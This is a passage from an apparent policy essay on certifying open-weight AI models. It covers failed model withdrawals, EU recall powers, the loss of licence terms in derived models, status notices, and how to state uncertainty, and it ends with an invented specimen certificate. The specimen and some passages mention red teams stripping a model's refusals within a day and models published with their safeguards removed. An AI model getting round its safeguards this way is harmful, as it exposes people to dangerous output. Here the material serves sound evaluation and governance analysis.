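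These certificates cover finished systems with a particular purpose, and an open-weight model is usually only a component of such a system. If a diagnostic tool built on an open-weight model loses its certificate, the manufacturer may have to stop selling the tool, but the model's weights stay on the internet.

### What happened when developers tried to take models back

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. According to Android Authority, the team apologised and said that it was unfamiliar with the new release process and was completing the test. A press report summarised in Slashdot's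 *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) says that Microsoft required approval from an internal safety board before publication, so the researchers had broken a condition set by their own company.

More than two years later, the model was still in use. In July 2026, the page for one re-uploaded copy, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Other people had posted versions converted for different kinds of hardware, including MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* and MLX Community's *WizardLM2-8x22B-4bit-mlx*, which had only 26 downloads in a month. Nobody seems to have counted all the copies.

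Commercial hosts also kept WizardLM-2 8x22B available. OctoAI launched the model at almost the same moment Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Another host, Featherless, still listed it in May 2026 (*WizardLM-2 8x22B*, 2024). Both companies were probably within their rights, because the re-uploaded page gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permanently and irrevocably permits copying and sharing.

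The WizardLM-2 case is good evidence that withdrawing a model within hours can fail to remove it. It is much weaker evidence of how far the withdrawal reduced use, because nobody knows how many people would have downloaded the model if Microsoft had left it up. The missed test also does not mean that the model was especially dangerous.

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into speech, in August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft (2025) removed the code from the project's page after finding that people had used it in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. In December it released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft (2025) supplied the voices in a pre-processed form and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team.

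The withdrawal was only partial. In 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered weights for one of the earlier models, with about 35,000 downloads, compared with 649,000 for its replacement, VibeVoice-Realtime. A replacement can evidently attract far more use than the model it follows, but this one was also smaller and faster, so safety may have had little to do with its popularity. Someone who wanted to imitate a particular person's voice would still have had good reason to choose the old model.

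Platforms can also act without the developer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many similar ones stayed up. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed.

Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows how much easier it is to stop a hosted model than an open-weight one. The export-control order covered only foreign users, but the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam describes.

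### Who could act on a lapsed certificate

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out that open weights can divide control of a model among the organisation that releases it, the site that distributes it, the team that fine-tunes it and the business that builds a product with it. Each of them could respond to a lapsed certificate, but only within its own part of the chain.

| Who responds | What they could do | What it would change |
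|---|---|---|
| The developer's official repository | Remove the weights or display a warning | New users would have to look elsewhere or would see the warning |
| Other hosting platforms | Remove re-uploaded copies and label modified versions | Casual users would find the model less easily |
| Cloud providers | Stop offering the model as a ready-made service | Their customers would have to switch, though some could load their own copy onto a rented computer |
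| Regulated businesses | Stop using the model or have it tested again | Use would fall quickly if a regulator or insurer required a current certificate |
| Public buyers | Exclude the model from new contracts | New public use would stop, but existing systems might run for years |
| The developer, in its next release | Publish a safer and better model | Many honest users would move of their own accord |
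| A malicious user with a private copy | Ignore the lapse | Nothing |

The other rows still matter despite the last one. Some potential attackers don't have a copy yet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal by platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But removal does the most good in the first hours, and the lapse of a certificate after 18 months would come far too late for that.

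Businesses are easier to influence. MacCarthy argues that outlawing open models that fail a safety assessment would drive them underground, and counts this in favour of a ban. Few hospitals or banks would knowingly run an illegal model. A lapsed voluntary certificate would put less pressure on these businesses, unless a contract, an insurance policy or a regulation referred to it.

A developer could try to create that pressure with a licence that allows commercial use only while the certificate is current. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that private companies will probably obey such terms because of the legal risk. But it also notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and that a developer may have no way to sue someone who got the model from another user. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports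 no known case, as of the end of 2024, of a developer going to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even after clear misuse. Such a licence would therefore mostly affect companies with lawyers who check the terms. These companies are unlikely to misuse the model, but without the licence condition they might well keep running a faulty version.

### How conditions disappear from modified models

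A certificate's conditions also have to reach people who use modified versions of the model. Restrictions on harmful uses have the same problem, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how well these restrictions survive modification. They examined 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025, identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions, and traced 133,812 models derived from them in up to ten steps by fine-tuning, merging, compressing and similar changes.

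The share of derived models that still showed a restriction roughly halved with every 1.31 steps. If all the models start with one, the share left after *n* steps is about

0.5^(*n*/1.31)

which is 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four.

Xu and colleagues also checked how often public information was enough to establish whether a model was restricted. It was enough for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because, from there on, public information is insufficient for at least 80% of models.

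A copy of a model automatically has the original's abilities, but someone has to carry over its restrictions by hand. Ordinary software preserves restrictions better. In PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, each package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form. Xu and colleagues scored licences there from 0 (fully permissive) to 1, starting from packages with strict terms. The average score fell to 0.42 after two steps along the dependency chain, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three.

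An expiry date written on a model's page would probably disappear in the same way. Xu and colleagues simulated rules that a platform might impose to keep restrictions visible. When models inherited their parents' terms, the horizon didn't lengthen until the platform enforced the rule in more than half of the missing cases. Requiring every uploader to declare terms had an effect at lower enforcement rates, raising the average horizon from 7 steps to 8.5 at 50% enforcement and to 19.8 at 75%.

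Inheritance did badly largely because many model families start from a model with no stated terms. A certified model would have terms to pass on, so a platform could automatically mark its descendants "derived from Model M, whose certificate has lapsed". This requires uploaders to name the parent model honestly, and anyone with something to hide won't. The label would still help a business that picks a modified version without knowing its origin. Most derived models are also only a few steps from the original, where a label is easiest to maintain.

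The study is limited evidence about certificates because it covers one platform at one time and measures only what the public can see. A legal obligation may still apply after every mention of it has disappeared.

### Monitoring without a host

Someone also has to discover when a certificate should lapse early. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March 2026, reviews how organisations monitor AI in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

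The review found few trusted standards for what to monitor or how. Some participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, or what anyone would do with the report. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and their contents depend heavily on news coverage. Companies may be unable to share their logs, which can contain personal data. A developer usually learns how people use its model only if the business running it monitors that use and passes the information on.

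All this applies even to hosted systems. For downloaded weights, Tse and colleagues suggest relying on indirect evidence, such as patterns of misuse on similar hosted models, checks on publicly posted versions, and a shared system of incident warnings. Developers can also build identifying marks into the weights so investigators can trace a modified copy to its source. People can remove these marks with some effort, but the UK AI Security Institute thinks they could still be useful, much as fingerprints are in criminal investigations.

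Retesting is much easier, because published weights stay available. The FDA had to wait for Makena's confirmatory trial, which began in 2009, before the drug was approved, and took about nine years. Recruitment was difficult in the United States partly because women there could get the drug without joining the trial. An AI certifier can get new evidence about capabilities within weeks, even if it learns little about actual misuse. It is therefore more able than a drug regulator to discover that a certificate is wrong, though less able to act on that discovery.

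Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the way it is released. Most of those changes never happen to a fixed set of published weights, so the certifier should also retest when outside conditions change, such as when somebody publishes an attack that takes fewer resources or software that makes the same model much more capable.

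### What the European Commission can order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act contains the strongest power on paper. If necessary, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's commitments binding.

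These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so there is very little record of how they are used. They cover open-weight models. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose a systemic risk.

Withdrawal is easier to carry out than recall, because the developer can remove the weights from its own pages. It is less clear what recall would require. The Act defines the term only for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to achieve" their return to the provider, or to take them out of service or disable them. On that wording, a developer might satisfy a recall order by asking users to delete the model and giving them a replacement, even though no fine, however large, would enable it to retrieve their copies.

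The order would also bind only the provider, not someone else who had re-uploaded the same file. Tse and colleagues note that someone who changes a model significantly can become the provider of the new version, but the Commission would have to find that person before it could apply an order to them.

National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk. They can order the companies responsible to correct, withdraw or recall a system, so they could act against a business that had built a product on the model. But the Act's duties on organisations that use AI don't extend to people using it for personal, non-professional purposes. Together, the powers available in the EU could remove a model from most lawful commerce in Europe. That would greatly reduce accidental harm there but do little to prevent deliberate misuse, especially by people elsewhere.

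### Conditions before publication and promises after it

A certifier can attach requirements before or after a model is published, but it has far more influence before. At that stage it can check that the developer has met a condition, and refuse to sign if it hasn't. After publication, the developer already has most of what it wanted from the certificate.

Before release, the certifier could require the developer to register the checksum of the weights, publish a filter alongside them, keep the training data and earlier versions needed to produce a corrected model, and pay in advance for several years of retests. It could also require the developer to arrange for the main download sites to display the certificate's current status. These conditions would all make the certifier less dependent on the developer's goodwill after release.

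US drug law has moved the same way. Since December 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Makena's confirmatory trial was under way before approval and was still slow, so an early start alone does not prevent delay. An AI certifier can go further by holding the money for a retest and running the retest itself.

Some duties can't be moved forward, such as correcting a flaw that nobody has found yet. Suppose it would cost the developer *C* to keep such a promise. If it breaks the promise it loses a deposit *D*, and it also loses a future certificate worth *V* if it turns out to want one, which has probability *q*. On financial grounds alone, it will keep the promise only if

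*C* < *D* + *qV*

Suppose the repair costs $2 million, the deposit is $500,000, and there is a 40% chance that the developer will want another certificate worth $3 million. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of $1.7 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. A deposit of $1 million would raise that expected cost to $2.2 million, making it cheaper to keep the promise. If a developer is about to go bankrupt or leave the business, *q*, the chance that it will want another certificate, is near zero, so the deposit has to cover nearly the full cost of the repair.

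Nobody can keep a promise to "prevent misuse of the model" or to "recall the model if necessary", so a certificate that includes one misleads its readers about what will happen if something goes wrong.

### Expiry dates and status notices

The main argument for an expiry date is that it stops people from relying on old claims. It gives a hospital a reason to check whether a model is still suitable, and its supplier a reason to pay for another test. The certificate also runs out even if the certifier loses interest or closes.

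The argument against expiry dates is that people may misunderstand what has expired. Expired medicine should be thrown away and an expired passport will stop a traveller at the border, so people may assume that a model with an expired certificate is no longer in use. An expiry date can also look like a guarantee that the model is safe until then. And when a certificate lapses, people may not know whether testers found a serious problem or nobody paid for a renewal.

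One alternative is a permanent, dated record of the tests, which stays true but doesn't cover anything that happens afterward. The certifier can fill that gap with a public status notice, a page it keeps up to date with the current standing of each certificate.

The difference between these arrangements can be large. The earlier example was the claim "we know of no way to remove these safeguards for less than $1 million", with a 30% chance each year that somebody publishes a cheaper way. If that can happen at any time in the year, the average time readers will see a false claim over three years is as follows.

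| Arrangement | Average time on display while false |
|---|---|
| Claim stands for three years with no updates | 14 months |
| Certificate expires every year, with renewal only if the claim is still true | 4 months |
| Status notice, corrected one month after the discovery | 20 days |

A status notice does best because the certifier can update it after the discovery, whereas an expiry date is fixed in advance. But the result in the last row depends on the certifier continuing to watch for problems. If it stops, a notice marked "current" will stay that way indefinitely, and its readers will be no better off than those in the first row.

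It therefore makes sense to keep a permanent dated record of the tests, with a status notice that expires. The notice would show when the certifier last checked, and would change to "no longer monitored" if the certifier missed the next check. NIST's separate lists of historical and revoked validations are a good model because they let a buyer tell an old certificate from a bad one. The certificate should give the notice's address and the checksum of the weights, so that someone who receives the weights privately can still look up their status.

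An entry might read: "Not monitored since March 2028. Copies remain in circulation and cannot be recalled." That wording removes most of the false impression of control. But the notice would change what people do only if a health regulator or a public buyer required a current status, as US federal agencies do for encryption.

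## How a certificate should state what remains uncertain

A certificate whose status is up to date can still mislead people who think "certified" means more than it does. Research on what the public thinks drug approval means gives some idea of how common this mistake might be.

### How people read approvals

FDA approval means the agency has concluded that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. It does not mean that the benefits are large or that anyone knows all the serious side effects, as Schwartz and Woloshin explain in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. Their randomised trial of 2,944 US adults, published in 2011, found that 39% of the public thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects, according to Global Family Doctor's summary, *Communicating uncertainties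 about prescription drugs to the public*.

The trial also tested whether a short explanation would help. Participants chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who read that lower cholesterol doesn't always lead to better health. In a choice between two heartburn drugs, explaining that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety raised the share choosing the older one from 34% to 53%.

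Some participants also got advice on which drug to ask for, but the advice made no further difference. This is encouraging for a certifier, who can explain a doubt without telling readers what to do about it. The choices were hypothetical, though (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011).

A newer survey, reported in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, Cherla asked 1,105 US adults whether they would take a new cancer drug, then showed them a brief statement about a gap in the evidence and asked again. The share likely to take it fell from 67.4% to 57.3%. The most effective statement explained that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours, and that its effect on how patients feel or how long they live was unknown. There was no control group that answered twice without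 reading a statement, so some of the fall may come from asking again.

Professionals misread approvals too. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* found that 83% of respondents wrongly thought approval requires clinically significant results, statistically significant results or both. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted took part, so the true figure could be quite different. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reports an FDA survey of 1,744 adults in which more than half knew that approval means the benefits outweigh the risks, but 17.5% thought an approved drug would cure the condition.

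### Seals on AI systems and smart devices

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications. A "trustworthy AI" label made people trust a system more and say they were more willing to use it. A label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust further, so extra detail does not necessarily make readers more careful. In the largest experiment, with 846 people, seeing a labelled system also lowered trust in an unlabelled one. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that other researchers have found no effect from AI certification labels.

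Readers may also ignore who did the checking. In *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb showed 179 people a smart speaker with or without a government security label. More than 75% were at least somewhat concerned about the speaker's security without the label, and fewer than 45% with it. Whether an outside laboratory had audited the product or the manufacturer had vouched for it made no detectable difference. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but a certifier should still state prominently who ran the tests and who paid for them.

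Buyers can see even a stated limit as a selling point. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) describes an online shopping exercise with almost 6,000 people. A plain label guaranteeing security updates until August 2026 made them 13 percentage points more likely to choose a device than if it had no label.

Outright warnings don't always change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a flattering AI system with or without a warning. The more specific warnings slightly lowered trust in the system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. The drug explanations may have worked better because participants could choose another drug. If so, a certificate should help readers more when it compares the model with an alternative.

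### Four ways to express a doubt

A confidence bound from a run of failed attacks covers only attacks like those tested, as the combination lock example showed.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" to mean at most 10%. It separately rates its confidence in a finding based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. A certifier could use the same scale for attacks that nobody has tried, for example by writing that it is "very unlikely" that anyone will push a model past a stated limit within two years. This statement would be the certifier's opinion, since no test can measure that probability.

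Readers can check probability estimates like these once there are enough of them. If a certifier gives each of 20 models a 10% chance of failing, about two should fail. If the estimates are right and the failures are independent, the chance of six or more failures is only about 1%. But one new method of attack could defeat several models at once, so six failures could still be bad luck rather than a sign that the estimates were wrong.

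Drug labels often list what nobody has studied. The original label for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, stated that its safety and efficacy beyond one year were unknown. The drug soon came off the market after two cases of an often fatal brain infection. Doctors could learn from the label how little experience there was with the drug, even though it gave no warning of the infection.

The wording of such a list matters. When the FDA approved the weight-loss drug Belviq, it required a long trial to check for heart attacks and strokes, partly because similar drugs had damaged people's hearts. The label said only that Belviq's effect on heart disease and deaths "has not been established". Schwartz and Woloshin object that this wording hides how strong the doubt is and which way it points. An AI certifier would make the same mistake by writing "longer training was not tested" when the model's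 score was still rising at the end of the test.

In 2020 the manufacturer withdrew Belviq at the FDA's request, after the trial showed more cancers among people taking it. Even a better label would not have named that harm, because a list of gaps can include only those somebody has thought of. Regulators also leave out gaps they know about. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *New cancer drug approvals*, found that FDA reviewers had identified 213 uncertainties in the trials of 52 cancer drugs. The labels reported 26% of them, and 48% of those important to the approval decision.

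A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a demanding version in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask the people who write a safety case to search for "defeaters", reasons part of the argument might be wrong, and to record how they answered each one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Bloomfield and Rushby think no single measurement can capture confidence in a system, and that they consider the supporting evidence, the objections and the remaining doubts separately.

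Their method also favours steps in which the conclusion follows strictly from the premises. "Every attack we tried failed" does not imply "no attack will succeed". To connect the two, the assessor has to write down an extra assumption, such as "no untried attack works better than the ones we tried". Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on that assumption, and dispute it. The safety case still can't describe an untried attack or show how likely it is.

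### Three uncertainties that one number hides

Suppose a certifier reports a 73% chance that a model will stay below a danger limit for two years. That figure combines the chances that the test score is accurate, that no untried attack would have done better, and that changes after release won't push the model over the limit.

Two models can have the same total for different reasons. If these three chances are 98%, 80% and 93% for Model M and 80%, 98% and 93% for Model P, multiplying them gives about 73% for both. Removing all the measurement error would raise the first chance to 100%. That would bring Model P's total to 91% but Model M's to only 74%, so Model M needs new test teams with different ideas.

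Measurement error is the easiest of the three to reduce. If a model answers 41% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% range is roughly 34% to 48%, and using 800 questions would halve its width. Better testing before release does much less to reduce uncertainty about later changes, such as cheaper attacks or new uses of the model.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) summarises a similar division by Bloomfield and Rushby. They distinguish doubts about the quality of the evidence, doubts about outside circumstances the developer can't control, and doubts about the reasoning. A certifier who keeps these separate can tell readers which doubts more testing would reduce and which need checks after release.

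### A specimen certificate

The model, results and assessors below are invented. The last column shows whether an entry is a measurement, a judgement or a plain fact.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| File certified | Model M, version 1.0, identified by the checksum printed here in full. Modified versions are not certified. | Measured |
| Claim | Two professional teams, each with $5 million and six months, could not get Model M to answer half of 200 unpublished questions on dangerous pathogens. We know of no way to do so within that budget. | Measured, but the limit of one half is a judgement |
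| Attacker covered | A professional team with machine-learning skills, graduate training in microbiology and the budget above, starting from the original weights. Governments and better-funded groups are not covered. | Judgement |
| Tests and results | Team A reached 41% (95% range 34% to 48%) and Team B 36%. Team A's score rose from 37% to 41% in the last two months. Both teams removed the model's refusals within a day. | Measured |
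| Comparison | On 20 November 2026 Model N, public since June, scored 43% after the same training as Team A's version. The test cannot tell the two models apart. | Measured, but the choice of Model N is a judgement |
| Not tested | Hacking; pathogen documents supplied in the prompt; use together with other models; accidental harm in ordinary use. | Fact, as far as the assessors know |
| Chance of a later failure | The five assessors put the chance that someone will publish a version able to answer half the questions within two years at 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 45%. | Judgement |
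| Dissent | One assessor voted against certification because Team A's score was still rising. | Judgement |
| What would make the claim false | Someone finds a scoring error that puts either team's result at half or above, or finds a way to reach half within the stated budget. | Judgement |
| Issue and status | Issued on 1 December 2026. The certifier hired both teams, and the developer paid. The status page says when the certifier last checked the claim. | Fact |
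| Recall | Once the weights are public, nobody can recall, repair or switch off the copies. | Fact |

The last column is included because a precise figure can make the choices around it look equally precise. Team A's measured 41%, for example, is judged against a 50% limit that somebody chose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that test results are uncertain measurements that depend on choices such as how to sample. When choosing between tests on incomplete evidence, they say, somebody has to judge which differences matter.

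The certificate lists all five estimates because their average, 21%, would hide the disagreement. Towards the end, Team A was gaining two percentage points a month. The dissenter objected because, at that rate, the team would reach 50% in another four and a half months. The other assessors presumably expect the gains to shrink. Readers can see what the assessors disagree about and which further test would help settle it, though they can't tell who is right.

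The most important limits should be on the first page, next to the claim. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study in which 518 people saw security labels for smart devices. Few scanned the QR code linking to more information, even after learning what it was for. The sentence about recall is therefore of little use if it appears only on the status page.

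### Two overclaims, rewritten

A certifier should report what was tested, what the result was, and what was not tested. For example, a certifier could write: "After six months and $5 million of work by Team A, Model M answered 41% of our pathogen questions, below the 50% limit we set beforehand. We did not test its hacking ability." These results would not justify writing "Model M is safe to release", because the tests covered only one danger and the decision to release also depends on the model's benefits, which the certifier did not assess.

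A certificate that says "Model M is tamper-resistant" combines two opposite results into one claim. The evidence supports a more specific statement: "Both teams removed Model M's refusals within a day. Given $5 million and six months, neither team could get it to answer half of the pathogen questions." A business that relied on the refusals to protect its customers would need to know the first result, while someone worried about biological weapons would care more about the second.

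A developer could still put the old wording in its announcement, and a single word can have a large effect. AJMC, a journal on managed care, reports a trial in which 597 people read descriptions of a cancer drug. When the description included the word "breakthrough", 25% rated the drug as very or completely effective, compared with 11% without it. A certifier could require developers who mention the certificate to quote the whole claim.

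### Whether so many qualifications make it useless

A minister or hospital manager might reasonably complain that this certificate doesn't state whether to go ahead. The complaint is fair for some qualifications. For example, the certifier should leave out "AI models can behave unexpectedly" because it is true of every model and changes nobody's decision.

The dissent in the specimen could change a decision. Suppose an official will accept at most a 4.8% chance that the model proves dangerous, as in the earlier break-even example, and thinks a version able to answer half the questions has a one in five chance of being dangerous in practice. With the middle estimate of 15%, the chance of danger is 3%, and the official would accept the model. With the dissenter's estimate of 45%, it is 9%, and the official would refuse. A certificate that said only "passed" would hide this disagreement from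 the official.

Certifying a model is separate from deciding to release it. The certifier gives a yes-or-no answer about the limit, while whoever decides on release must also consider the benefits, the alternatives and how much risk is acceptable. For example, the FDA approved the weight-loss drug Belviq because it judged the dangers of obesity to be greater than the drug's possible harms, while the European regulator concluded that the benefits did not outweigh those harms. They might still have disagreed if the uncertainty had been described better.

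Decision makers can save work by setting their own rules in advance. In a National Academies report on drug regulation, Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, recommends standard procedures for making and communicating regulatory decisions. A public buyer could announce, for example, that it will accept only models that pass with at most one dissenting assessor and have been tested for hacking. Its staff could then apply the rule without interpreting each certificate from scratch.

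This reply works less well when nobody independent makes the release decision. At present the developer usually decides, and it has an interest in treating a pass as permission. It may also lose customers by being candid. A study in Communications of the ACM found that shoppers preferred a device with no security information to one whose label admitted poor practices, because they did not assume the worst when information was missing. The researchers therefore recommend making labels compulsory. Without such a law, large buyers could get part of the same effect by treating an uncertified model as at least as risky as one with a poor certificate.
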